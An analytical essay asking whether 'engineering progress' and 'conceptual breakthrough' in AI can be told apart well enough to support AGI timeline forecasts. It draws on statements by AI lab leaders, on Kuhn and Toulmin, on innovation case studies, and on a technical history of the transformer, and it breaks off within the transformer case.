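# Engineering Progress and Conceptual Breakthrough in AI: Whether the Line Between Them Is Well Defined

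## What the distinction is and why forecasts depend on it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Researchers and company heads often publish forecasts, called timelines, of when it will arrive. Many timelines depend on how the forecaster divides the remaining work into two kinds. The first is engineering progress, where people broadly know their goal, their method and how they will tell whether they have succeeded, as when a company trains a larger version of a model it already has. The rest, if there is any, requires a conceptual breakthrough, which is an advance that needs a new idea. The division matters because a company can get more computers and engineers by spending more money, but it is much less clear that spending more produces new ideas.

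*What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) applies the same division to progress beyond AGI. Two of its four pathways from AGI to superintelligence are "scaling models and data" and "technological paradigm shifts". Scaling means improving a model by using more data, parameters and compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run it) while keeping largely the same method. A paradigm is the set of methods and assumptions that a field shares in its ordinary work.

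### Two arguments

The case for a short wait usually runs like this:

1. Only engineering stands between today's AI systems and AGI. (*This premise needs the line.*)
2. Engineering goes faster when it gets more compute, capital and researchers.
3. Those inputs are growing fast and will go on growing for some years.
4. So AGI will come soon, and the growth of the inputs is a guide to when.

The case against runs like this:

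1. AGI requires at least one idea that nobody yet has. (*This premise needs the line.*)
2. More compute, capital and researchers do not reliably make new ideas come sooner.
3. So the growth of those inputs is no good reason to expect AGI soon.

To assert either opening premise, a forecaster has to say whether an advance that nobody has made yet will be engineering or a conceptual breakthrough. The claims about what speeds up engineering or ideas also depend on the distinction, though less visibly, because a generalisation about a class of work is of little use if nobody can tell what belongs to the class. The claim that inputs are growing is the only one that does not depend on the distinction, since anyone can count chips and dollars.

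Both arguments show less than people tend to think. The optimist also needs an estimate of how much engineering remains, because it could be a great deal. The pessimist has shown only that the date is hard to know, since a missing idea might turn up next month. To show that the date is far off, the pessimist needs a further premise, such as that ideas of the required size are rare.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later the start-up Safe Superintelligence, has given a reason why engineering and conceptual work should respond differently to money. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that companies love scaling because it is a very low-risk way to invest, since a company that buys more data and compute knows it will get something. With research, he said, a company can only tell its researchers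 to come up with something.

Sutskever also separates having an idea from bringing it to life, which may take compute or engineering. He says that in the 1990s people had good ideas, but their computers were too small to convince anyone of them. He thinks compute is now large enough that ideas are scarce, and that there are "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". He points out that AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, needed two graphics processors, and that no experiment in the paper introducing the transformer (the 2017 network design behind today's language models) used more than 64.

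Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, puts more weight on compute, even for developing new ideas. In *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution*, an April 2026 episode of the 20VC podcast (transcript on Versolexis), he said that a lab with many researchers and many new ideas needs a lot of compute, because an idea that nobody has tried at a reasonable scale may fail once it goes into the main system. Patel had raised a similar objection with Sutskever, who agreed that the transformer became the standard foundation only after people had validated it at higher and higher levels of compute. So the claim that more inputs do not bring ideas sooner applies, at best, to having ideas. More money can speed up the work of finding out which of fifty ideas is the good one, and neither Hassabis nor Sutskever estimates how much of the wait for a breakthrough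 comes from having ideas and how much from testing them.

### How developers make a large language model

The debate is mostly about large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network with billions of parameters, which are adjustable numbers that start at random values. In pretraining, developers have the network predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in text that totals trillions of tokens. After each batch of predictions, a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. As compute, data and the number of parameters grow, the average prediction error falls along a smooth curve. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws.

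The resulting model continues text well but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they push the model towards outputs that people prefer. More recently, they have also trained models to reason. As Sutskever describes it, the model gets a problem, takes thousands or even hundreds of thousands of steps, and produces a solution. A grader scores the solution, and that score becomes the training signal for every step. Mathematics and programming suit this method best because a machine can check the answers.

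Developers then fix the parameters and release the model. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the online AI magazine Transformer, describes the same sequence, ending with weights "frozen in time". A released model can use the text a user gives it, called its context, but it does not keep changing with experience as a person does. The ability to keep changing in this way is called continual learning, and several of the people below think it is the main thing missing.

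### Who relies on which argument

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a nearly pure version of the argument that AI progress is engineering. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that he still holds a hypothesis he formed in 2017, the "Big Blob of Compute". On this view, cleverness and new methods do not "matter very much" and only about seven things do: raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working as everything grows, and two that help keep the calculation numerically stable. He says reinforcement learning fits the pattern, since scores on mathematics contests and many other tasks rise in a straight line against the logarithm of training time, so each doubling of training adds the same amount to the score. He puts the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center"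 within ten years at 90%, and thinks it is probably only a few years away. His list treats an objective that "can scale to the moon" as an input like the others, though finding one may not be a matter of engineering.

Hassabis is near the middle. In January 2026 he told the journalist Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that scaling existing ideas might be enough or that AGI might take "one or two more" big innovations. When pressed, he leaned towards needing more innovations, and suggested continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of context, and long-term reasoning and planning. By April, on 20VC, he said there was "a 50/50 chance there's some things missing". Either way, he expects large models of the present kind to be a key component of AGI, and is unsure only whether they will be all of it. He also told Kantrowitz that scaling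 up "also involves innovation", which makes the two harder to separate.

His forecasts for AGI changed over the same months. In January he said five to ten years. In February, according to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026), he said five to eight, and in April he saw a "very good chance" of AGI within five. These were spoken answers to differently worded questions, so the change may not mean that he had come to see the missing ideas as less necessary. Asked in April whether his estimate had changed over time, Hassabis said "Not really." DeepMind's founders had guessed in 2010 that AGI would take about twenty years.

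Sutskever argues that an idea is missing. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and says that the field is now back in "the age of research again, just with big computers". He thinks a hundred times more scale would make a difference but would not transform everything, because the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He later clarified that he expects scaling to keep yielding improvements without a stall, but that "something important" will still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). He has an opinion about what is missing, but told Patel that circumstances make it hard to discuss.

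Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now chairman of the start-up AMI Labs, goes further and doubts LLMs themselves. Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026) reports that at a conference in June 2026 he spoke of "a requirement for new paradigms" and said there would be no country of geniuses in a data centre next year. He wants world models, systems that learn how the physical world behaves and predict the effects of their own actions. His claim is stronger on some occasions than others. eWeek's *Yann LeCun, Meta's Former AI Chief, Launches $1B Startup* quotes him calling it "complete nonsense" that LLMs could be extended to human-level intelligence, but at the June conference he allowed that better language models could be one path, if "kind of a slow way". If LLMs are merely slow, AGI does not strictly need a new paradigm,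 and LeCun is arguing about speed.

These men disagree less about the facts than one might expect. None of them denies that LLMs need far more examples than people do. LeCun's favourite illustration is that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours, while fully self-driving cars still do not exist. He used it again in Seoul in October, according to *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Sutskever thinks evolution may explain how quickly the teenager learns, since our ancestors needed good eyes. He does not think it explains mathematics or programming, which our ancestors did not need but people still learn quickly and reliably. To him, this suggests that people "might have just better machine learning, period", and therefore that there is a principle left to find.

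Amodei grants that there is a "genuine puzzle" here but guesses that it does not matter. He places training somewhere between a person's learning and human evolution, so he considers it unfair to compare training with one lifetime of experience. He also says that trained models adapt very well to whatever is in their context. As a precedent, he cites GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model that learned from a narrow body of mostly literary text and did poorly on other kinds. Its successor learned from a broad range of internet text and began to generalise. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way as developers widen the range of tasks.

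The precedent is a good one because what looked like a missing ability turned out to be a shortage of varied data, but it does not show that poor generalisation today has the same cause. Transformer's article finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working and describes the contrary view as a hunch. But Sutskever also expects scaling to keep producing gains, so those gains would not show whether he or Amodei is right. That depends on whether continued scaling closes the generalisation gap, which is not yet known.

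Although Sutskever thinks an idea is missing, the near end of his 5-to-20-year estimate falls well within Amodei's ten years. The researchers are also forecasting different things. Sutskever's estimate is for a system that learns as well as a human. Hassabis, in the fuller transcript published as Kantrowitz, *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, requires every human cognitive capability, including the ability to produce a new theory of physics on Einstein's level, as well as physical skill. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, says that seven years ago he would probably have called today's models AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. Researchers may therefore disagree about what is missing partly because they define AGI differently.

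Every side also has a financial stake. Investors have put $3 billion into Sutskever's company and $1.03 billion into LeCun's, in both cases for a different approach, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind sell models of the current kind. These stakes are a reason to want a line that an outsider could check, though not a reason to think any of them insincere, since people do found companies on what they believe.

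### Four tests

For either argument to work, the line between engineering and breakthrough has to be well defined. That comes to four requirements.

1. *There is a stated criterion.* Someone can write down what makes an advance a breakthrough without falling back on words like "big" or "fundamental". Hassabis's "really big, insightful innovations" conveys what he has in mind but gives nobody else a way to apply it. Asking whether goal, method and test of success were broadly known at the start is a better candidate. Continual learning shows how it would work: the goal is plain enough, and the method, Hassabis says, "has not been cracked yet".

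2. *Competent judges who apply the criterion agree.* People who know the field, working separately from the same facts, mostly put the same advance on the same side. A few hard cases do no harm. Disagreement about the very advances on which AGI is supposed to depend would be fatal, since each forecaster could then assert his own opening premise and nobody could correct him.

3. *It can be applied before the fact,* using only what people knew when somebody proposed the advance. Both arguments are about work that nobody has done yet, so a label that only historians can award is of no use to them. Sutskever's undisclosed idea is an extreme case. If it succeeds, many will call it the missing breakthrough, and at present no outsider can say what it is.

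4. *The verdict does not depend on the timeline one already holds.* Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in three years and, for that reason, files continual learning under engineering. If he then offers "only engineering remains" as his ground for saying three years, he has argued in a circle. Agreement among judges does not rule this out, because a panel whose members all expect AGI soon might agree perfectly and all be reading their labels off the date. The check is to give the same advance, described in the same way, to people with short timelines and people with long ones, and see whether the labels come back the same.

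## Five things "conceptual breakthrough" can mean

Two people can agree on every fact about an advance and still disagree about whether it was a conceptual breakthrough, because one may mean that nobody had thought of it before and the other that it changed the field. At least five senses of the phrase matter for forecasts of AI, and each is opposed to a different sense of "engineering."

1. *New idea.* When somebody proposed the advance, its central idea appeared nowhere in the field's earlier work. Engineering is then the use of ideas already on record.
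2. *Broken assumption.* To accept the advance, people in the field had to give up something that their ordinary work took for granted. Engineering is work that leaves those assumptions standing.
3. *No plan.* Nobody, however well informed, could have written down in advance the steps that led to it. Engineering is work for which somebody could have.
4. *Large effect.* The advance greatly improved what people could do, or changed much of the work that followed. Engineering is small improvement.
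5. *Inputs not enough.* More compute, data or staff applied to the older ideas would not have reached the same result within a stated budget and time. Engineering is whatever they would have reached.

Famous cases such as Copernicus's astronomy plausibly meet all five criteria, which may be why the phrase seems to have one meaning. Many other advances meet only some of them.

### New ideas

People can often settle whether an idea is new as soon as somebody proposes it, by comparing it with earlier work. They cannot do this for an advance that nobody has proposed, so a forecaster can only claim that the ideas already on record will or will not be enough.

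Whether an idea is new depends on how precisely one describes it. Newton's inverse square law states that the pull of gravity weakens with the square of the distance. In Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), a collection of essays about the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, the philosopher John Watkins points out that Pierre Duhem had found many forerunners of the law, including Hooke, Kepler, Copernicus and, earliest of all, Aristotle, who held that bodies move toward the earth's centre. If Aristotle's idea counts as an early version, Newton's law was not new. If only the exact formula counts, many routine adjustments are also new, because nobody has published those particular numbers before.

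So the criterion needs a rule about detail, but people seldom give one. *The structure of invention* (2007) sets aside "mere improvement" and deals with technologies that "depart in some deep sense from what went before". This defines the article's scope well enough, but two readers could apply "deep" differently.

A new idea may also have little effect for a long time. Sutskever argues that computers in the 1990s were too small to show that some good ideas worked. If he is right, the work that later made those ideas succeed was engineering in this sense, even if the results surprised people.

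### Broken assumptions

The usual source for the second criterion is Kuhn (1962). *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* defined a scientific revolution as an episode in which an incompatible new paradigm replaces all or part of an older one. Between revolutions, scientists do what Kuhn called normal science, which he compared to solving puzzles. A puzzle in his sense is a problem that is sure to have a solution, so finding a cure for cancer or designing a lasting peace may not count. Someone who measures a wavelength knows almost everything about the result in advance. If the result falls outside the expected range, colleagues usually blame the scientist rather than the theory.

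Kuhn would have objected to equating "engineering progress" with "normal science". In his contribution to the 1970 volume, he denied that the puzzles of normal science resemble the problems of applied science and engineering, and he insisted that solving them is not work for hacks. A narrower distinction carries over to AI, between work that leaves a field's shared assumptions alone and work that changes them.

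A judge can apply this criterion before an advance happens if the advance can already be described. In 1962 Kuhn wrote that finding life on the moon would destroy existing paradigms, because they seemed to rule it out, but that finding life in some less familiar part of the galaxy would not. He could judge both discoveries before anyone had made them because he knew what each would consist of. A forecaster who says only that AGI needs "something" for continual learning has not described the advance well enough for a judge to compare it with present assumptions.

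The project in which an advance arises is also weak evidence of whether the advance is conceptual. Niels Bohr's work on the atom began with a project that would have looked routine. By Kuhn's account, he set out to improve the approximations in a paper on the energy that charged particles lose as they pass through matter. To his surprise, he found that Rutherford's model of the atom was mechanically unstable, and by 1913 his attempts to deal with this had led him to a new theory of the atom.

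### Toulmin's objection and Kuhn's reply

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin thought that Kuhn could not maintain a distinction between normal and revolutionary change in science. In *Does the Distinction between Normal and Revolutionary Science Hold Water?*, his chapter in the 1970 volume, he compared the problem to one in the study of fossils between 1825 and 1860. Georges Cuvier had explained the gaps in the fossil record by catastrophes too sudden and violent to have natural causes. Louis Agassiz, who developed the theory, had to assume more and smaller catastrophes to fit the evidence. Eventually there were so many minor catastrophes that they showed regularities of their own, and it was no longer plausible that they lay beyond natural explanation. Agassiz's camp had lost, without at first noticing, the criterion that separated a catastrophe from ordinary change.

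Toulmin believed that Kuhn was going the same way. As he read the 1962 book, a revolution brought a complete breakdown of understanding between supporters of the old theory and the new. But many physicists who worked through the years from 1890 to 1930 moved from Newton's system to Einstein's and could afterwards give their reasons, which they should not have been able to do if the break had been absolute. And if Kuhn now meant to count smaller misunderstandings too, almost every generation of scientists with ideas of its own would be making revolutions. All that remained was a series of greater and lesser changes that differ "in degree". (Toulmin also doubted that the idea was new. He thought that R. G. Collingwood had made the philosophical point more clearly some twenty-five years earlier.)

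Toulmin ended by asking how large the gap between two generations' ideas must be to count as a revolution, which calls for a stated criterion.

Kuhn replied that he had not retreated, because his 1962 book already treated small episodes, such as the discovery of Uranus, as revolutions. He also argued that the geological analogy supported him. The geologists had disagreed about whether catastrophes had natural causes, but also about whether sudden, violent events played a major part in the earth's history, and the believers in gradual change lost that second argument. "Even today we do not treat tidal waves as special cases of erosion," he wrote, although both have natural causes.

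He then compared revolutionary discoveries with normal science. Ampère's theory of the electric circuit was revolutionary, at least for French electricians, because it separated the effects of currents from those of static charge, which they had treated together. Ohm's law was also revolutionary because it made people reunite concepts that they had been applying separately to current and to charge, and they resisted it for that reason. The Joule–Lenz law, which gives the heat that a current produces in a wire, was normal science because physicists already knew the effect and had the concepts they needed to quantify it. Lavoisier's discovery of oxygen came with a new theory of combustion. The discovery of neon caused little surprise, since helium had already supplied the notion of an inert gas and a column for it in the periodic table.

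These examples make the criterion fairly clear. The test is whether a group of researchers had to give up any of its assumptions. Kuhn admitted, however, that when asked whether a development was normal or revolutionary, he usually had to answer that he did not know. Answering requires close historical study of the group's commitments before and after the change, and often of how people received it at the time. A forecaster can study, at best, the group's commitments before the change.

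Kuhn also said that the question can't be answered without asking "for whom?" Oxygen was a revolution for chemists, but for most mathematical astronomers it was just another gas. He had made the same point about X-rays in 1962, writing that astronomers could accept them as a mere addition to knowledge, while for Kelvin, Crookes and Roentgen, who worked on radiation theory or cathode ray tubes, they violated one paradigm and created another. In the reply he added that the relevant communities may have a hundred members or fewer.

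This answers part of Toulmin's objection. Once one names a community, the gap between old and new ideas no longer has to be large by some absolute standard, because it is enough that those people gave up a commitment. Some commitments still matter more than others, so differences of degree remain, and whether they undermine a forecast is a separate question. On this account, the claim that "AGI needs a new paradigm" is incomplete until somebody says whose paradigm. For arguments about timelines, the sensible choice is the community whose present work is supposed to lead to AGI, mostly the people who train large language models. LeCun's world models might then break with something this community relies on, even if some roboticists found them ordinary.

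Kuhn meant all this for mature sciences, where people share a framework detailed enough to guide their choice of problems. In fields without one, he thought, people keep criticising the foundations and starting again, so there is little to overthrow. In the same volume, the historian L. Pearce Williams responded to news that computer scientists had eagerly adopted the idea of a paradigm by comparing them to a drowning man clutching at a straw. The comparison may fit today's AI less well. People who train large models share a training objective, a procedure for adjusting parameters and an expectation about what scaling will bring, so a new idea would have something definite to contradict.

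### Work that nobody could plan

Researchers can keep all their assumptions and still have no idea how to proceed. Kuhn writes that in normal research, scientists can often foresee the result in detail while the way to reach it stays very much in doubt. He gives the example of eighteenth-century scientists who failed to derive the moon's observed motion from Newton's laws. Some suggested altering the inverse square law at small distances, but in 1750 one of them worked out how to apply the laws as they stood. No assumption had to be dropped, yet nobody had been able to list the steps beforehand, since otherwise someone would presumably have taken them.

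That "presumably" is the criterion's weak point. We know from the record that nobody had a plan, but we can only infer that nobody could have had one, which is harder to support. When Hassabis says that researchers have not yet cracked a method for continual learning, he is reporting that no plan exists today. A competent team might still write one next year out of familiar parts.

Before work is done, it is easier to find evidence that it is engineering than that it needs a conceptual breakthrough. If a company can specify the goal, the method and the test of success, that is a good sign the work is engineering, though the method may fail. We can conclude little from a company's inability to specify them. Some philosophers argue that nobody can predict a new idea in detail without already having it, but even if they are right, we still wouldn't know which of the remaining problems need a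 new idea.

It is also unclear how detailed a plan has to be. "Train the same model with ten times the compute" is clearly a plan. "Fund fifty research groups and keep whatever works" is a plan of a sort, but if it counts, an advance nobody could foresee becomes engineering as soon as somebody funds a wide enough search. This criterion can distinguish engineering from conceptual breakthrough only if the plan has to name the method that will work, not just a procedure for finding one.

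People who judge research in retrospect face a different problem, because published papers make it look tidier than it was. Williams gives the example of Michael Faraday, whose electrical experiments of the 1830s seem in print to follow one from another, like puzzle-solving. Faraday's diary and letters, Williams reports, show that he had been testing fundamental hypotheses about matter and force since 1821. Historians who had read different documents could easily disagree about how far he was following a plan.

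### Large effects, and tennis rackets

When people call something a breakthrough in conversation, they often mean mainly that it mattered. Scholars of technology have the same habit. Schoenmakers and Duysters report a clear consensus that radical inventions drive technological, industrial and social change. Yet according to *Dispersion Measures and Out of the Box Innovation*, the literature has no consistent account of what makes an invention radical. Most of the research measures an invention's influence by its forward citations, the citations it receives from later patents. The article uses backward citations, the earlier patents an invention cites, to find inventions far from a firm's existing expertise. An invention can score high on influence and low on distance from earlier work, or the reverse.

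If the definition of a breakthrough includes influence, then "breakthroughs drive progress" is true whatever happens, because work without influence doesn't count as a breakthrough. *How Innovative Are Innovations?* argues for measuring how innovative something is separately from its impact, so that people can study how the two are related.

Kristina Dahlin and Deans Behrens of the University of Toronto tried to do this with a three-part definition. In *When is an invention really radical?* (2005), they call a successful invention radical if it is novel, unique and influential on later technology. Roughly, a novel invention differs from earlier ones and a unique one differs from others of its own time. They split the definition because observers can judge novelty and uniqueness before an invention reaches the market, but can judge influence only afterwards. The first two criteria therefore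 identify *potentially* radical inventions, and the third shows whether an invention really was an agent of change.

They tried the definition on tennis rackets. In the mid-1970s the usual American racket was laminated wood with an oval head of 60 to 70 square inches, as it had been since the late 1920s. Of 581 racket patents granted between 1971 and 2001, six (about 1%) met their conditions. Industry experts regard two of the six, the oversized racket and the wide-body racket, as radical inventions.

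The result gives some support to the definition, since a procedure that anybody can repeat found two inventions that people in the trade also single out. The test is small, though, and agreement on two of six is not impressive. Checking whether the procedure and the experts agree would also require asking the experts about rackets the procedure rejected. Tennis rackets are also an easy subject. Each invention is described in a dated document that states what is new about it, and a racket in 2001 does the same job as a racket in 1971. Advances in AI are often harder to date and to separate, and what people want from the systems keeps changing.

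For forecasters, the division between before and after is the more useful part. Novelty and uniqueness help identify candidates early. But nobody can tell on the day an advance appears whether it will have a large effect, so in this sense no breakthrough can be identified beforehand.

### The same parts in a new arrangement

Dividing progress into engineering and breakthrough also leaves no good place for inventions that change how a product's parts fit together. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) distinguishes a product's components from its architecture, meaning the way the components work together, and uses this distinction to define four kinds of innovation. An innovation is incremental if neither the basic ideas behind the components nor the links between them change. It is modular if only the ideas change, as when a digital telephone dial replaces an analogue one,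 architectural if only the links change, and radical if both change.

Their example is a maker of large ceiling fans. A better blade is an incremental improvement, and central air conditioning would be a radical one. A portable fan uses much the same blade, motor and controls, but the designer has to balance the size of the motor against the blade and the weight of the housing in ways that didn't matter for a ceiling fan.

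They tested the framework on the makers of photolithographic aligners, machines that align a patterned mask with a silicon wafer and shine light through the mask to print a circuit. In a two-year study they collected research costs and sales for every product-development project from 1962 to 1986, and interviewed over a hundred people. They found four waves of architectural innovation, and each time the leading firm failed to make the transition.

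In 1973 Kasper Instruments supplied about half of the market for contact aligners, in which the mask touches the wafer. Contact can damage the mask, so the next generation of aligners held it slightly away from the wafer. This seemingly minor change meant that the mechanism that sets the gap, which had hardly mattered before, became critical to whether the machine worked. Kasper modified its old mechanism only slightly, and when customers complained about accuracy, it blamed many of the problems on the customers' processing errors. A Kasper team then examined the rival machine from Canon, whose main advance was a redesigned gap mechanism, and called it "merely a copy". Canon took 67% of cumulative sales of the new type of aligner, against Kasper's 8%, and Kasper left the industry in 1981.

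Henderson and Clark grant that Kasper had other troubles, including several rapid changes of top management. Much of their evidence also comes from interviews held years later, when everyone knew who had won, although they sent their histories back to the participants for correction. Even so, the "copy" verdict is striking because skilled engineers reached it with the machine in front of them. They checked the machine against the features that had mattered in their own and found nothing new.

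Canon's aligner meets some of the five criteria but not others. Its design was new, though it used old optical principles. It contradicted an assumption that Kasper's engineers relied on, but nothing in the science of optics. It had a large effect on the industry. Someone who had to call it either "engineering" or a "breakthrough" would have to ignore half of these facts, and the choice might depend on whether they thought first of the parts or of the whole machine. The same thing can happen when researchers argue about a new neural network design, because neural networks are also made of connected components.

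Performance in the industry also improved greatly without new principles. The first aligners printed features of about fifteen to twenty microns, and by 1990 some could print features smaller than half a micron, at least a thirtyfold improvement. The basic design concepts had not changed since the technique was first developed. Henderson and Clark add that the differences between their four kinds are matters of degree.

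### What more inputs could have done

Arguments about timelines depend most on the fifth criterion. Optimists who claim that the remaining work goes faster with more compute, capital and researchers are close to saying that those inputs, applied to present ideas, will be enough. Pessimists are close to denying it. Whether the missing piece is new, or upsets anybody's assumptions, matters to both sides mainly as a clue to whether those inputs will be enough.

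Its definition has to include a budget and a date. Almost any improved method saves compute, so a rich enough company could often match it by spending more on the old method, and researchers can estimate how much more. Very few advances would count as breakthroughs if spending were unlimited, but a great many would if it were limited to this year's budget. The definition also needs the words "applied to the older ideas", because extra staff may look for new ideas, and if whatever they find counts as a product of more staff, every advance would count as engineering.

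Even with those terms fixed, the criterion depends on how far the old method would have gone without the advance, and hardly anyone keeps funding the old method afterwards to find out. Before the advance, a forecaster can only extend the old method's trend and judge whether it will reach the goal, and that judgement is a large part of a timeline forecast. When Sutskever and Amodei differ over whether further scaling will close the generalisation gap, they disagree about whether this criterion is met, and neither can settle it by pointing to a feature of the missing idea.

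GCA, which led the market for an early generation of aligners called steppers, kept pushing the limits of each component after Nikon had changed how the optical system fitted with the rest of the machine. GCA's engineers had great difficulty understanding why Nikon's machine performed better. They could not match it by working harder on the old design, although Nikon's machine required no new science. So more inputs can fail to produce an advance, at least at one firm, even when the advance isn't much of a new idea.

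The table shows how each criterion does on the four tests. The entries on agreement are the least certain because they are based on single cases rather than a panel of judges.

| Criterion | Can it be stated exactly? | Do judges agree? | Does it work before the fact? | Is it independent of the timeline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New idea | Yes, with a rule for how closely to describe the idea | Often, but Kasper saw a copy where customers saw an improvement | Yes, once somebody has proposed the advance | Mostly, since everyone can search the same record |
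| Broken assumption | Yes, for a named community | In clear cases; Kuhn often did not know | Only if one can already describe the advance | Mostly, if people name the community first |
| No plan | Only with a rule for how detailed a plan must be | Doubtful, since papers tidy up the research | In one direction: a plan is evidence, its absence is weak evidence | Partly; trust in an untested plan tends to go with a short timeline |
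| Large effect | Yes, with a measure and a threshold | Yes, if they accept the same measure | No | Yes afterwards; beforehand it is a forecast |
| Inputs not enough | Yes, with a budget and a date | No; Sutskever and Amodei disagree | Only by extending the old method's trend | No; the verdict is a large part of the timeline |

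## Three test cases: transformers, residual connections and RLHF

Developers use transformers, residual connections and RLHF to build today's large language models. People often say that all three looked incremental when they appeared and later proved decisive. If so, experts at the time misjudged three important cases, and it would be hard to sort future advances into engineering and breakthroughs. The papers and the surviving conference reviews and press coverage support "proved decisive" fairly well, but they support "looked incremental" mainly for RLHF.

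### The transformer

Until 2017 the leading neural networks for language were recurrent. A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of it, called the hidden state. It computes the state after the tenth token by combining that token with the state after the ninth. The LSTM, the best-known recurrent network, adds gates, which are learned controls on how much of the old state the network keeps at each step.

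*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains the drawback. A computer can turn all the words of a sentence into vectors (lists of numbers) at once, but it must compute the hidden states one after another, which extra processors do not speed up. Because of this sequential step, training time grows in proportion to the length of the text.

Early translation networks also had a memory problem. An encoder squeezed the whole source sentence into a single fixed-length vector, and a decoder wrote the translation from that vector. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) guessed that this vector was a bottleneck, and they let the decoder search the source sentence for the relevant parts each time it produced a word. With this addition, which became known as attention, their network translated English into French about as well as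 the best phrase-based system of the time.

Attention soon became common, but nearly always as an attachment to a recurrent network. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, threw out the recurrent network and kept the attention. An attention layer in their transformer works on a text roughly like this:

1. The layer multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to make three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. Loosely, the query stands for what the position is looking for, the key for what other positions can match it on, and the value for the content it passes along.
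2. For a given position, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every position. A high number means a good match.
3. It divides each number by the square root of the length of the key vectors. Long vectors tend to give large dot products, which would push the next step into a region where training signals almost disappear.
4. A function called softmax turns the numbers into positive weights that add up to 1.
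5. The output for the position is the average of all the values, using those weights.

Written for all positions at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, this is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. In one example from the paper's appendix, several of the attention calculations for the word "making" put weight on "more difficult", which comes a good deal later in the sentence. A recurrent network would have had to carry "making" through every word in between.

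The calculation for one position doesn't depend on the result for another, so a graphics processor can do them all at once as a few large matrix multiplications. A recurrent layer needs a number of sequential steps proportional to the text's length $n$, while a self-attention layer (attention within a single text) needs a constant number. But self-attention compares every pair of positions, so its work grows as $n^2$. For a sentence of 50 tokens and vectors of length $d=512$, as in the paper, a self-attention layer still does less work, on the order of $n^2d$ = 1.3 million operations, compared with $nd^2$ = 13 million for a recurrent layer. Self-attention needs more operations than recurrence once the text is longer than $d$ tokens.

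Without recurrence, the network has no information about word order, so Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sines and cosines to each word's vector to mark its position. They also ran eight smaller attention calculations, called heads, in parallel in each layer so that different heads could pick up different relations between words.

Few of the transformer's parts were new. Vaswani and colleagues describe their attention function as identical to an existing one except for the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. Other researchers had applied self-attention to reading comprehension and summarisation, and a few had even used attention without a recurrent network. Three earlier designs, the Extended Neural GPU, ByteNet and ConvS2S, were also meant to reduce sequential computation, and used convolutions, which combine neighbouring positions in parallel. The transformer's residual connections came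 from image recognition. Vaswani and colleagues claimed that theirs was, "to the best of our knowledge", the first model for turning one sequence into another that relied entirely on self-attention.

On a standard English-to-German test, the larger transformer scored 28.4 BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human reference translations. The best earlier result was 26.36, from several ConvS2S networks combined. Training took three and a half days on eight graphics processors.

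### How people judged the transformer

The machine-learning conference NIPS published *Attention is All you Need* (2017) along with its reviews. Reviewer 1 described a "quite strikingly different approach" but wrote that none of the underlying techniques were "strikingly novel in themselves". The reviewer considered combining them, and working out the details needed to match LSTMs, "a major achievement". Reviewer 2 praised "an entirely novel architecture without recurrence or convolutions". Reviewer 3 was positive but brief, and hoped for a longer version of the paper.

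Reviewers 1 and 2 agree more than the quotations suggest. Reviewer 1 looked at the parts and then at the whole, while Reviewer 2 went straight to the whole. Like Reviewer 1, Kasper's engineers checked the features of Canon's aligner one by one, but they stopped there and so took it for a copy. In Henderson and Clark's terms, the transformer is mostly an architectural innovation.

None of these reviewers treated the paper as a small step. Reviewer 1, who had spent a lot of time rebuilding the model, called the paper a "clear accept" and expected it to affect language processing "almost instantly". The reviewer also reported that it was "already the talk of the community" and that many people were trying to replicate the results. People therefore recognised the transformer's importance for translation and related tasks within months.

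The reviewers did not foresee how far the transformer would spread. All three reviews discuss only translation, parsing (working out a sentence's grammatical structure) and other tasks that turn one sequence into another. *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2017) is a survey first posted two months after the paper, and its section on the transformer mentions good results on "tasks ranging from translation to parsing". Vaswani and colleagues looked a little further. They had tried the model on parsing to see whether it would generalise, and they planned to extend it to images, audio and video, but nothing in their conclusion suggests they expected a general-purpose assistant.

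Whether the transformer was a new idea depends on how specifically one describes it. Using attention was already a three-year-old idea, but translating with attention alone was new, as far as the transformer's inventors knew.

The transformer did break the assumption, at least among translation researchers, that a good model has to take in language step by step. Vaswani and colleagues described recurrent networks as the "firmly established" state of the art and asked readers to give up that belief, though ConvS2S and ByteNet had already weakened it. The field kept its other tools, such as gradient descent, the encoder and decoder, and the translation tests.

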